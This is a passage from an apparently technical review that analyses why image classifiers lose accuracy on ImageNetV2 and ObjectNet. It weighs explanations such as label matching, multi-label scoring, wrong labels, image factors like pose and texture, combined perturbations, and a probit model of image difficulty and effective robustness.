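Some of the ObjectNet drop may also come from how its classes were matched to ImageNet's. An ordinary classifier never sees class names, but the people who match the classes do, and ImageNet's names can mislead. Volkov and colleagues report that the class "ear, spike", nominally the spikes of cereal plants, mostly shows corn. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) found that a text-and-image model got every picture in the "canoe" class right when the name was changed to "kayak". ObjectNet's workers saw only a few words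 describing each object, so what they photographed may differ from what ImageNet shows under a matching name. Borji lists padlocks and combination locks, and envelopes and letters, among ObjectNet's easily confused pairs. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the drop comes from the matching.

### Accepting any valid label on ImageNetV2

ImageNetV2 has the same image source and class names as ImageNet. The main suspicion is that it contains more multi-label images, to which more than one class label correctly applies. Shankar and colleagues give the example of an ImageNet picture labelled "picket fence" in which people in wedding clothes stand in front of the fence. Top-1 accuracy counts the prediction "gown" as an error. More pictures like this would lower classifiers' scores on ImageNetV2 even if they recognised objects equally well in both sets.

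In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested this by scoring each of 315 models in three ways on both sets.

| Scoring | Drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|
| Top-1: the first answer must be the official label | 6–14 points |
| Any valid label: the first answer may be any correct label | 0–11 points |
| Multi-label score: the model must find all correct labels | 0–6 points |

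Seventy-eight of the models lost less than one point when any valid label counted as correct. Anzaku and colleagues conclude that the reported drop comes largely from single-label scoring.

For the third score, they give a model as many guesses as the picture has valid labels. If a picture has three labels, they compare the model's top three answers with those labels. They average the results separately for pictures with one label, pictures with two labels, and so on, then average these group averages with equal weight.

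It is not entirely clear how Anzaku and colleagues scored each picture. Their published formula measures the share of the 1,000 classes on which the model's list of labels and the correct list agree. If a picture has one correct label and a model gives one wrong label, the lists disagree on two classes, so the model would score 99.8%. Every model would score close to 100%, yet the ten best scores reported for an artificial test set range from 67% to 75%. Anzaku and colleagues must have used another formula, probably the usual one in multi-label research, which divides the number of labels on both lists by the number on at least one. Under that formula, a model that gives two labels for a picture with two correct labels, and gets one right, scores 1/3.

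The equal weighting of the groups matters more. The original set has 39,394 pictures with one label and 161 with five, and both groups count the same. If a model lost 12 points on pictures with one label and nothing on the other four groups, its average would fall by only 2.4 points. Equal weighting gives both sets the same mix of label counts, as a calculation of the remainder does, but that mix resembles neither set, and results from a group of 161 pictures are imprecise. A 6-point gap on this score therefore can't be treated as half of a 12-point gap in top-1 accuracy.

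Even among pictures with the same number of labels, the median multi-label result was mostly lower on ImageNetV2. Anzaku and colleagues acknowledge this in their results, but their conclusion that the models do equally well or better on ImageNetV2 is stronger than those results support.

### Two sets, two labelling procedures

Anzaku and colleagues found that 16% of ImageNet's validation pictures and 48% of ImageNetV2's have more than one valid label. The two rates come from different labelling projects and may not be directly comparable, but a difference this large could explain much of the drop. For example, if top-1 accuracy were 30 points lower on multi-label pictures, raising their share by 32 percentage points would lower overall accuracy by almost 10 points.

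The labels for the original set come from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), which collected label suggestions from several models. People reviewed only the 24,889 of the 50,000 pictures on which at least one model disagreed with the official label. The rest kept a single label without a check. About 30% of the reviewed pictures ended up with several labels.

Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, labelled ImageNetV2 more thoroughly. Two people examined every picture and could choose from 20 labels suggested by EVA-02, a leading ImageNet classifier. More experienced annotators then revised 6,425 of the 10,000 pictures and could add labels that the first annotators had missed. A model's first answer is more likely to match a valid label when a picture has more of them, so the more thorough labelling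 raises scores on ImageNetV2 more than on ImageNet.

The rate depends heavily on the procedure, even for the same pictures. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) lists earlier estimates for ImageNet ranging from about 20% to 40–60%. Its own review of a few top models found that nearly half of the answers still counted as mistakes were valid, even though an earlier project had already added labels to those pictures. Another 40% were obvious errors.

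Volkov and colleagues then annotated all 50,000 validation pictures from scratch to create ReImageNet. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes and drew a box around each object that a person notices at once. They could consult suggestions from several models, and they revised the class definitions as problems came up. They found several valid labels on 33.3% of the pictures, twice the rate that Anzaku and colleagues used for the original set. They also judged about 12% of the official labels wrong and found no object from any ImageNet class in 3.8% of the pictures. The team published before finishing a second round of checks, but expected only small changes.

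### One procedure for both sets

Shankar and colleagues labelled both sets in the same way. Three of them judged whether each answer that 72 models gave on about 20,000 pictures from each set was correct. At this stage, 18.2% of the ImageNet pictures had more than one correct label. They later re-reviewed 1,000 pictures from each set, this time including the answers of the five people who took the test. In these samples, 30.0% of the ImageNet pictures and 34.4% of the ImageNetV2 pictures had more than one correct label, as Anzaku and colleagues report from the supplement.

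The difference of 4.4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it may be close to zero. It also limits how much of the accuracy drop the mix of single- and multi-label pictures can explain. If top-1 accuracy were 30 points lower on multi-label pictures, raising their share by 4.4 points would lower overall accuracy by 1.3 points. Even if a classifier got every single-label picture right and every multi-label picture wrong, the loss would be only 4.4 points.

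When any valid label counted as correct, the models still lost 5 to 8 points on ImageNetV2 (8.4 for ResNet-50, against about 12 in top-1 accuracy). The change in scoring removes perhaps 3 to 6 points, more than the extra multi-label pictures can easily explain. This is partly because the new scoring makes both tests easier, so there are fewer errors overall and the gap between the sets shrinks. ResNet-50's error rate is about 1.5 times as high on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet under either scoring (about 36% against 24% in top-1, and 24.3% against 15.8% with any valid label).

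Anzaku and colleagues note that Shankar and colleagues do not say which of the three ImageNetV2 test sets their sample came from. Top-1 accuracy would have dropped by only about 4 points on an even mixture of the three, so a remaining drop of 5 to 8 points suggests that the sample came mostly from MatchedFrequency, the hardest set.

The five trained people's accuracy differed by less than one point between the two sets. If wrong or arbitrary labels had caused the networks' loss, people should have lost accuracy too, since their answers were scored against the same labels. Shankar and colleagues also looked at two groups of pictures that are especially easy for people. One contains only the 590 classes of inanimate objects, which excludes the dog breeds that caused many of the human errors. The other contains pictures that took people a median of one minute or less. In each cell, the first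 figure is for ImageNet and the second for ImageNetV2.

| | Inanimate objects | Pictures labelled within a minute |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.5%, 72.8% | 86.8%, 79.6% |
| Best network tested | 95.0%, 89.1% | 96.2%, 92.3% |
| Five trained people | 97.0–99.1%, 96.7–99.8% | 97.6–99.5%, 97.5–99.7% |

Both networks still did worse on ImageNetV2 in these groups, while people scored close to 100% on both sets, so doubtful labels are unlikely to explain most of the drop. The people had an advantage because all five took part in the final review of the labels. But two of them had no role in the first round of labelling, and they did about as well on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet.

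Even careful annotators can disagree enough to change a network's measured accuracy by about as much as the drop that remained for the best networks. Volkov and colleagues scored EVA-02 on the 20,000 ImageNet pictures that Shankar and colleagues had labelled. It got 96.3% with the older labels and 91.2% with ReImageNet's, excluding the few pictures without a valid label in each set. Any comparison of ImageNet with ImageNetV2 therefore needs labels from a single procedure.

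### Wrong labels in the newer sets

Volkov and colleagues estimated how many labels in ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet are wrong, without relabeling either set. They kept only the pictures on which GPT-5.4 and the text-and-image model SigLIP2-g gave the same answer. These models tend to make different errors, so an answer they share is usually correct. If it conflicts with the official label, the label may be wrong.

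| | Conflict rate on ImageNet, same classes | Conflict rate on the newer set | Pictures on which the models agree | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 4.74% | 11.15% | 6,801 of 10,000 | 436 |
| ObjectNet | 5.30% | 8.96% | 11,916 of 18,574 | 436 |

The rate on ImageNet measures how often the two models agree on a wrong answer, since the ReImageNet labels are the standard there. Volkov and colleagues subtract it from the rate on the newer set and multiply the difference by the number of pictures on which the models agree. For ImageNetV2, (0.1115 − 0.0474) × 6,801 gives 436 wrongly labelled pictures, or 4.4% of the set. The estimate for ObjectNet's shared classes is 2.3%. They call these estimates lower bounds, because the pictures on which the models disagree may also have wrong labels.

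The calculation assumes that the models behave alike on the old and new pictures, as Volkov and colleagues acknowledge. This assumption is doubtful here, because the accuracy drop itself suggests that models may behave differently. If the new pictures are harder, two models will more often agree on the same wrong answer, and the calculation will wrongly attribute that agreement to the labels.

The scoring behind the conflict rates also differs between sets. For ImageNet, a model's answer could match any of the ReImageNet labels. The newer sets appear to have been scored with their single official labels, so some conflicts there come from valid second answers rather than wrong labels.

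Wrong labels matter for the drop only if they are more common in the new set. Standard ImageNet accuracy uses the original labels, about 12% of which Volkov and colleagues consider wrong, so label errors lower that score too. Estimating their effect on the drop would require comparing both sets with their official labels, or relabeling both. The 4.4% figure is therefore not a share of the ImageNetV2 drop, and 2.3% would be a small part of the ObjectNet drop even if a classifier lost a correct answer on every such picture.

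### Why the explanations overlap

Engstrom and colleagues' correction for selection frequency accounted for 8.1 of the 11.7 points lost on ImageNetV2, leaving 3.6. Adding 3 to 6 points for valid second labels and 4.4 for wrong ones would bring the total to between 15 and 19 points, more than the whole drop. The sum is too large because it counts the same pictures more than once. For example, if a picture of a wedding party is labelled "picket fence", few workers will pick it as a picture of a fence, a classifier may give the valid answer "gown", and the label will look wrong if two models agree on "gown".

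When two causes overlap, the number of errors credited to each depends on which is corrected first. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier makes 12 more errors per 100 pictures on a new set than on the old one. Eight of these errors are on pictures with a low selection frequency. In four, the classifier named another valid object. Three errors belong to both groups, so the two causes together cover 9 of the 12. A tester who corrects for selection frequency first will credit it with 8 errors and valid second labels with 1. A tester who corrects for second labels first will credit selection frequency with 5 and second labels with 4. The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives 6.5 and 2.5, respectively.

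For the real sets, a tester would have to group the same pictures by both selection frequency and number of valid labels. Engstrom and colleagues' votes and Shankar and colleagues' labels provide much of the data needed. For pictures in both collections, a tester could measure how much of the accuracy drop the number of valid labels still explains among pictures that people find equally easy to recognise.

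## Which factors predict errors when many are recorded or varied?

On ImageNet pictures, networks make errors most often when an object has an odd texture, belongs to an unusual subtype or is partly hidden. Pose and background, which are roughly the factors ObjectNet varies, differ in most pictures but are associated with comparatively few errors. They may still have been good choices for ObjectNet, because networks lose much more accuracy when a tester rotates objects to extreme angles than when poses differ as they do in ordinary photographs. Studies with longer lists of factors have mainly added candidates for explaining the remaining accuracy loss, and have rarely measured how much of a drop those candidates explain.

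### Errors on ordinary photographs

ImageNet-X's annotators could tick several of the 16 factors for each picture and also explained the differences in a sentence. For most of the analysis, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues kept only each picture's top factor, using a language model to find the ticked factor closest in meaning to the explanation.

They then compared 2,200 models using the error ratio:

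error ratio = (1 − accuracy on pictures with the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy).

A ratio of 1 means that a model's error rate on pictures with the factor equals its overall error rate. One vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a grid of patches, was 84% accurate overall, so its error rate was 16%. Its ratios for texture, subcategory and occlusion were between 2.02 and 2.11. At a ratio of 2.11, the error rate is 0.16 × 2.11, or about 34%.

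| Factor | Pictures on which annotators ticked it | Pictures on which it was the top factor |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 39,862 | 15,031 |
| Background | 35,467 | 14,743 |
| Subcategory (such as a minivan among cars) | 3,606 | 586 |
| Texture (such as a shorn sheep) | 878 | 283 |
| Another object in the way | 219 | 80 |
| Several prominent objects | 1,837 | 41 |

Annotators marked pose on 80% of the 50,000 pictures and background on 71%, but the models did comparatively well on pictures where either was the top factor. The pattern was similar across very different models. Models trained on more data did better on every factor, while training methods meant to make models more robust brought no clear improvement.

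A factor can have a high error ratio and still account for few errors. Texture, subcategory and blocking by another object were the top factor for only 949 pictures, about 2% of those with a top factor, so they account for about 4% of the vision transformer's errors. If the model did as well on these pictures as on the average one, its overall accuracy would rise by only about 0.35 points. Pose or background was the top factor for 65% of the pictures, so even at an error ratio of 0.9, these two factors would account for 58% of the errors.

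Some ratios are also imprecise because they are based on few pictures. With 80 pictures, a measured ratio of 2 has a margin of error of about 0.6, so the order of the three worst factors is uncertain.

### What the labels can and cannot show

Annotators ticked "pose" for any difference in an object's pose or its place in the picture. Few ImageNet photographs show a chair upside down, so a low ratio for pose is weak evidence of how networks handle the upside-down chairs in ObjectNet. A very common factor also can't have a high ratio. If 80% of pictures have a factor, its ratio is at most 1.25, even if every error occurs on those pictures. Keeping only each picture's top factor raises this limit to about 3 for pose, but discards most of the ticks for rarer factors. Only 41 of the 1,837 pictures with several prominent objects remain in that group.

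Annotators compared pictures with typical ones, which were those that ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence. Models more accurate than ResNet-50 got 99.4% of these typical pictures right on average. An ImageNet-X factor therefore marks a difference from pictures that networks classify easily, which may not show how the object usually looks. Most of the labelled pictures also had only one annotator each. If annotators confuse two factors at random, those factors' ratios move closer together, much as labelling errors shrank the composition share in the earlier pose example.

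Wrong labels in ImageNet may explain part of the pattern. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared the original labels with the corrected ones from *Are we done with ImageNet?* and found the originals least reliable for the same factors on which the best networks did worst. A network that correctly names an unusual breed of dog is marked wrong if the label names another breed. They did not determine how much such cases contribute to the high ratios.

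Even with perfect labels, the ratios would show association, not causation. In *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2026) estimate causal effects from existing images by stating their assumptions about which factors influence which others. They report reliable estimates on natural and rendered images, but the approach depends on those assumptions being right.

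### Changing one thing at a time

With synthetic images, a tester can change one factor and hold the others fixed. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, built the SI-Score dataset this way by pasting objects cut from photographs onto uncluttered nature scenes. They used 614 objects from 62 classes and 867 backgrounds to make 611,608 images. One series varies the object's size from 1% to 100% of the image, another moves the object over a grid of 441 positions, and a third rotates it to 18 angles at each of four sizes.

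Training on more data made the accuracy of both ResNet-50 and a larger network more even across positions, angles and sizes, especially for the larger network. The improvement across sizes was greatest for objects that covered 10 to 20% of the picture.

The effect of object size also depends on details of the network. Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *SI-SCORE*, compared two ResNet-50s that differed in how they rescale their internal signals. One was more accurate on small objects, and the other was more accurate on objects that filled at least 40% of the picture. Vision transformers also kept more of their accuracy when the object was near the edge of the picture than convolutional networks with similar ImageNet scores did. Yung and colleagues warn that cut-and-paste pictures may have peculiarities, so they focus on comparing networks and put less weight on the absolute scores.

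*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* reports tests of 38 networks on 27,540 rendered pictures of 17 objects, including a forklift, a park bench and a tank. Each picture shows an object turned about one axis, against one of two natural backgrounds or plain grey. Accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 points lower on these pictures than on pictures of the same objects within 10 degrees of upright, with an average drop of 29.5 points. It was lowest at a rotation of about 90 degrees. The most robust network was EfficientNet-L2, the one trained on 300 million extra pictures.

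These drops come from a demanding test. It used only objects that ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when nearly upright, and it gives every angle equal weight, which ordinary photographs do not. The same study also used CO3D, a collection of real objects that people filmed while walking around them. The networks scored only 5.2 points lower on average on those pictures than on ImageNetV2 pictures of the same ten classes. CO3D covers a narrower range of poses, since a person walking around a bench sees its back but not its underside. The two tests also differ in cameras and objects, so the range of poses may not be the only reason for the different results.

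### A loss that every factor shares

*PUG* includes a companion to ImageNet with 88,328 rendered images of 724 3D models from 151 ImageNet classes. The images vary one factor at a time, such as camera angle, pose, size, texture, lighting or background.

| Pictures | ResNet-50's accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 81.5% |
| Rendered, camera moved around the object | 38.1% |
| Rendered, size varied | 35.7% |
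| Rendered, background varied | 29.5% |
| Rendered, texture varied | 27.0% |
| Rendered, light varied | 13.6% |

Even when only the camera moved around the object, accuracy was 43 points lower than on ImageNet. Such a large loss on every factor suggests a collection effect, a shift in accuracy shared by all the pictures from one data-gathering effort and not caused by the named factors. The rendering, the choice of models or the mix of classes could cause this shift. Measuring accuracy with every factor at its ordinary level would show how large it is. Without that measurement, nobody can attribute all 43 points to the camera, or all 68 points lost in the last row to light.

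Light caused the most errors in these pictures, but in ImageNet-X the networks did comparatively well on bright and dark pictures. This difference probably also comes from the chosen levels, because people rarely post photographs that are nearly black. A ranking of factors therefore holds only for the levels and network tested.

### Photographs sorted by what is unusual

Real photographs avoid the problems of rendering but are harder to control. *OOD-CV* (2021) describes a collection for ten classes of objects, such as cars, chairs and boats. Its makers searched the web for unusual pictures and kept only those that were unusual in just one way. In *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), Zhao, Wang and colleagues enlarged the collection, partly through searches in Chinese, and added occlusion by pasting people, animals and plants over the objects. The table shows how much less accurate ResNet-50 was on these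 pictures than on ordinary ones, after training on ordinary pictures of the same ten classes.

| What is unusual | Drop in the first version | Drop in the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 6.5 points | 18.8 points |
| Texture | 9.0 points | 16.3 points |
| Pose | 11.4 points | 7.8 points |
| Shape | 12.0 points | 15.2 points |
| Weather | 16.0 points | 12.4 points |
| Partial occlusion | – | 25.4 points |

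Context had the smallest effect in the first version and the second-largest effect in the second version, though the label and the type of network stayed the same. "Unusual context" includes whatever pictures the searches found, so adding pictures can change the effect as much as adding a factor can.

The effect of unusual context also depends on the task. Both versions crop each picture to the object before classifying it, which removes much of the context. In the first version, an object detector, which has to find the object in the whole picture, lost 37 points on its usual score when the context was unusual.

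The unusual pictures may also differ from the ordinary ones in unintended ways, such as their source. All pictures with an unusual context came from the new searches. If an unusual context does not make objects easier to recognise, the collection effect in that group of the first version was at most 6.5 points.

### When factors combine

The effect of a factor can differ between classes. In ImageNet-X, the vision transformer's errors on ships and snakes were associated with occlusion, while its errors on clothing and household goods were associated with style, darkness and texture. Its errors on dogs were associated with breed and the presence of other objects, but it performed well on unusual dog poses. An average over all classes would be a poor guide to any of these groups.

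A factor's effect can also depend on the level of another factor, as in the earlier example of upright and tipped objects. Suppose a network gets 80% of pictures right when they are rotated and 70% when they are shrunk. If a picture that is both rotated and shrunk fails exactly when it fails under at least one of those changes alone, combined accuracy is between 50% and 70%. It is 70% if every picture that fails when rotated also fails when shrunk, and 50% if no picture fails both separate tests. If the two failures are independent, it is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. A result outside the range means the combination changed the outcome for some pictures in a way that the separate tests could not reveal.

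In the unusual-pose study, networks lost 24.5 to 78.2 points of accuracy when objects were both smaller and rotated about all three axes. For most networks, accuracy under both changes was close to the product of the accuracies under each change alone. Even simple multiplication implies severe losses when there are many factors. Five changes that each leave 90% accuracy would together leave 59%.

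*OOD-CV* reports that combined factors lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate losses. Unusual pose alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 11.4 points and unusual context alone by 6.5, a total of 17.9, but the two together lowered it by 24.5. All six combinations in the first version exceeded the sum of their separate losses, by 1.4 to 8.0 points. However, the separate and combined groups contain different photographs, so the combined ones may be harder for other reasons. The paper describes similar amplification for all three of its tasks, but in its object detection results, pose and context together lowered the score by 46.5 points, slightly less than the sum of 47.2.

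Tests of other systems also give mixed results. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested programs that control a simulated robot from camera images and instructions. Success rates were 69.6% to 99.2% under each change alone, but 9.2% to 12.9% under three combinations of changes. Two of these combinations contained only two changes. If every test used the same tasks and starting positions, at most 61% of attempts could have failed under at least one of the two changes applied separately, but more than 87% failed when both were applied together.

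By contrast, *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026), which studies models that read and reason about text in images, found in a pilot experiment that three visual disturbances together mostly did about as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, or less. The combined damage can be less than the sum because a picture that is already unreadable cannot get much worse. The pilot used only one model, one dataset and one severity level.

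### Testing the same picture twice

A paired test gives a network the same picture with and without a change. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, divide the results into five groups: the network is right both times, loses a correct answer, corrects a wrong answer, repeats a wrong answer, or gives a different wrong answer. The accuracy drop equals the percentage of pictures with a lost correct answer minus the percentage with a corrected wrong answer, so a drop of 10 points can come from 10% lost and none corrected, or from 30% lost and 20% corrected.

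Pairing also makes the estimate of a drop more precise. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 pictures, accuracy falls from 70% to 60% because 14% of the answers change from right to wrong and 4% change from wrong to right. The margin of error for the drop is about 2.6 points, compared with about 4.2 points for two separate sets of 1,000 pictures with the same accuracies.

Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, studied combinations of factors by testing six robot-control programs on 400 matched starting situations at each of three levels of severity. They changed the camera, light, robot's starting position, image quality, movement accuracy and wording of the instruction, first separately and then all at once. They call it an emergent failure if a program passes all six separate tests but fails the combined one, and a compensated success if it fails a separate test but passes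 the combined one.

For one program at medium severity, 13.50% of the situations were emergent failures and 13.75% were compensated successes. The combined success rate was therefore only 0.25 points higher than the share of situations that passed all six separate tests, even though the outcome differed in 27.25% of situations.

In another of their results, 75% of the combined-test failures of a program called VLA-JEPA at low severity were emergent. This is less informative than it looks, because the program had passed all six separate tests in 88% of the situations, so about 88% of its combined-test failures would be emergent even if they fell on situations at random. VLA-JEPA also acts partly at random. When Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests with new random choices, the rates of emergent failure and compensated success stayed similar, but chance alone could produce similar rates each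 time. The program with the 27.25% result does not act at random, so this problem does not apply to it.

Wei and colleagues linked artificial changes to physical ones for ordinary image classifiers, using new photographs of 1,000 ImageNet pictures shown on a screen or printed on paper, taken under many camera and light settings. The average accuracy of their 44 classifiers fell below 20% under the worst settings, so the camera and light can cause large losses even when the object, pose and original background stay the same. Both are therefore serious candidates for explaining the unexplained accuracy loss on ObjectNet, though its phone pictures were probably not taken under such extreme settings.

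Wei and colleagues also tried to predict which pictures would fail. They took pictures that a classifier got right and ranked them by its average confidence in the correct class under 18 artificial corruptions, such as blur and noise. Under mild physical conditions, the 20% of pictures with the lowest average confidence contained 67% of the failures for screens and 45% for prints. Ranking by confidence on the clean pictures found 58% and 36%. When they swapped the scores between pictures of the same class, the ranking did little better than chance. This suggests that pictures of the same class differ in how easily a change makes them fail, so the class and the type of change aren't enough to predict which ones will.

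### Do more factors shrink the remainder?

None of these studies splits the accuracy drop on ObjectNet or ImageNetV2 among a longer list of factors, and none provides the matching labels needed to do so.

The ImageNet-X results give a rough limit on the drop in accuracy that a change in the mix of top factors could explain. If every picture in a new set belonged to the vision transformer's worst group, and the network did as well on them as on that group in ImageNet, its accuracy would be 66%, or 18 points below its ImageNet score. That is less than half the drop of about 45 points that Taesiri and colleagues' results show for another vision transformer on ObjectNet. For ResNet-50, which had a ratio of 2.48 for texture, the same calculation gives a drop of about 35 points. Both figures would require every picture to have an unusual texture or a similar difficulty, so the change in the mix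 of top factors probably explains much less.

More extreme levels of a factor could explain more of the accuracy loss, as the tests with rotated objects show. But testers would then have to record how far an object is rotated or how dark the picture is, because labels like "pose" or "darker" group mild and extreme cases together. Object size is the best example so far of an added factor that may reduce the unexplained loss, since cropping ObjectNet's pictures improved accuracy. The studies name most of the other factors as possible causes without showing how much of the loss they explain.

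A direct test would be to apply the ImageNet-X procedure to a sample of ObjectNet pictures, using the same typical pictures and instructions. Grouping the pictures by combination of factors would not work, because 16 yes-or-no factors make 65,536 combinations, more than the number of pictures in ImageNet's validation set. A tester could instead use Cai and colleagues' method, which handles many characteristics at once, and check whether the unexplained accuracy loss shrinks as factors are added.

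## Does a single scale of image difficulty account for the drops?

A single scale of difficulty fits the drops on ImageNetV2 very well. It does not fit ObjectNet, where networks with almost the same ImageNet accuracy now differ by more than 10 points, and where people recognise cropped objects about as quickly as they do in ImageNet. Even for ImageNetV2, the scale describes the drop better than it explains it, because the difficulties are inferred from the accuracies they are supposed to explain.

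### One number per picture and one per classifier

Recht and colleagues proposed a simple model to illustrate why accuracies on two test sets can lie so close to a line, though they did not mean it as the true explanation. In the model, each picture has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s. The chance that the classifier gets the picture right is Φ(s − τ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) that lies below x. This chance is 50% when skill equals difficulty and 84% when skill is higher by 1.

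Suppose that the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². To find the overall accuracy, draw a random number Z from the standard normal distribution for each picture, and count the answer as right if Z is below s − τ. That is the same as Z + τ being below s. The sum Z + τ is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ² + 1, so

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

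The inverse function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 80% is 0.84 and that of 95% is 1.64. Writing the formula once for each test set and eliminating s gives

Φ⁻¹(A₂) = u·Φ⁻¹(A₁) + v,

with u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1). On the probit scale, classifiers of every skill therefore lie on one line.

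For example, suppose σ is 1 in both sets and the new set's mean difficulty is 0.5 higher. Then u is 1 and v is −0.5/√2, or −0.35. A classifier with 80% accuracy on the old set has a probit of 0.84, which falls to 0.49, so it scores 69% on the new set. A classifier with 95% accuracy has a probit of 1.64, which falls to 1.29, so it scores 90%. The better classifier loses 5 points and the other loses 11, although the images are harder by the same amount for both. A drop can therefore shrink as classifiers improve, without any special gain in robustness.

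The invented shift of 0.35 turns out to be close to the real one for ImageNetV2.

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2, predicted from the shift | ImageNetV2, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (a method older than deep networks) | 35.1% | 23.1% | 24.1% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 42.5% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.5% | 72.2% |

A single number predicts all four accuracies to within 1.5 points.

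The random number Z stands for whatever makes a picture harder for one classifier than for another. It does not represent randomness in a trained classifier's answers, since the same picture always gets the same answer. The model assumes that the features that cause these differences are equally common in both test sets. If the new set has more of the features that make pictures harder for one particular classifier, that classifier will fall below the line.

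### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues used the line as a baseline for judging methods that are supposed to make classifiers more robust. Let β(x) be the accuracy on the new set that one would expect from an ordinary classifier with accuracy x on the old set. A classifier's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this expectation:

ρ = A₂ − β(A₁).

In the example above, a classifier that scores 80% on the old set and 72% on the new one has an effective robustness of 3 points, because the line predicts 69%. A classifier that scores 95% on the old set and 90% on the new one has none, even though its drop is smaller. A method could raise ρ by lowering accuracy on the old set, so Taori and colleagues also check whether it raises accuracy on the new set.

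Of the 204 models, 86 had training or design features meant to improve robustness, such as training on distorted images. These features gave little or no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Among the models trained on far more data, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes was 2.1 points above the line, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below it.

Training on more pictures of the same kind did not move networks off the line either. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on between a half and one thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell on both test sets, but the networks stayed on the line. In the model, a smaller training set lowers a network's skill without changing the relative difficulty of the two test sets.

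The line fits ObjectNet almost as well as it fits ImageNetV2. It explained 95% of the variation in ObjectNet accuracy between ordinary models when ImageNet accuracy was measured on the shared classes. *Accuracy on the Line* later reported similar fits for several other pairs of test sets. For the copies of CIFAR-10, the same line fit deep networks at every stage of training and much older methods, such as random forests.

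### Where the line fails

A single straight line does not fit the relation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of pictures chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 did little better than guessing on ImageNet-A. Among stronger models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. The pictures were hard mainly for ResNet-50 and weaker networks, and later networks improved on them quickly.

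*Accuracy on the Line* describes a more worrying case, in which programs look for tumours in tissue samples. Programs with 95% accuracy on samples from the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (the level of guessing) to 95% on samples from a new hospital, so the original score was almost useless for predicting the new one.

Random noise on CIFAR-10 pictures also broke the linear pattern, with an r² of 0.44. When the researchers gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the pictures, r² rose to 0.93. A second theory, which produces a line without assuming any scale of picture difficulty, led to this result.

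In this theory, there are two classes, and each picture is a long list of numbers consisting of a class signal plus random noise. A classifier takes a weighted sum of the numbers and picks a class by the sum's sign. Its accuracy is Φ(r), where r is the ratio of signal to noise in that sum. If the new set has a signal 0.7 times as strong and the same noise, every classifier's r is also multiplied by 0.7. New accuracies plotted against old ones on probit scales then lie on a line with a slope of 0.7, and a classifier with 80% accuracy falls to 72%. The signal may also shift in a random direction, but this hardly matters when the list is long and training gave the classifier no information about the direction.

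In this theory, two classifiers with different weights can tend to fail on different pictures and still have overall accuracies that lie on the line. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that one ranking of pictures by difficulty holds for all classifiers. The theory also suggests that training on other data that contain information about the shift could move a classifier above the line.

An experiment in the same paper supports this. Networks trained only on ImageNet can classify CIFAR-10's pictures, because ImageNet covers the same kinds of object. Their training gives them no advantage on the original CIFAR-10 test set over its copy, CIFAR-10.2. They lost less accuracy on the copy than the usual line predicts, but still lost some. This suggests that part of the usual drop comes from training on the original collection, and part from the copy's pictures being harder for current methods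 in general.

The kind of extra data matters too. Pretraining on ImageNet moved networks to a different line for wildlife photographs from new camera traps, but not for satellite pictures from later years. The paper suggests this may be because ImageNet shows objects from more viewpoints than fixed camera traps do, which would help with a new camera's angle, while satellite pictures are always taken from above.

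### Scores of recent networks

*DINOv3* (August 2025), which presents a vision network of the same name, compared leading networks under one procedure. The researchers left each network unchanged, trained a simple classifier on its features using ImageNet's training set, and tested the classifier on all three sets. DINOv3 learned from images without captions. SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and EVA-CLIP learned from web images with text, and AM-RADIO learned to imitate several earlier networks.

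| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 78.6% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0% | 80.2% | 68.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 79.3% | 71.9% |
| DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3) | 87.3% | 79.5% | 66.4% |

The drop on ImageNetV2 is now 7 to 9 points, and the difficulty model predicts most of the improvement since 2019. Its shift of 0.35 predicts accuracies of 81.3% for Perception Encoder, 81.0% for SigLIP 2 and 80.0% for DINOv3, all within 1.5 points of the measured values. The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to the percentage accuracies of older networks predicts only 78 to 79% for these three, so the probit scale predicts the newer networks better too.

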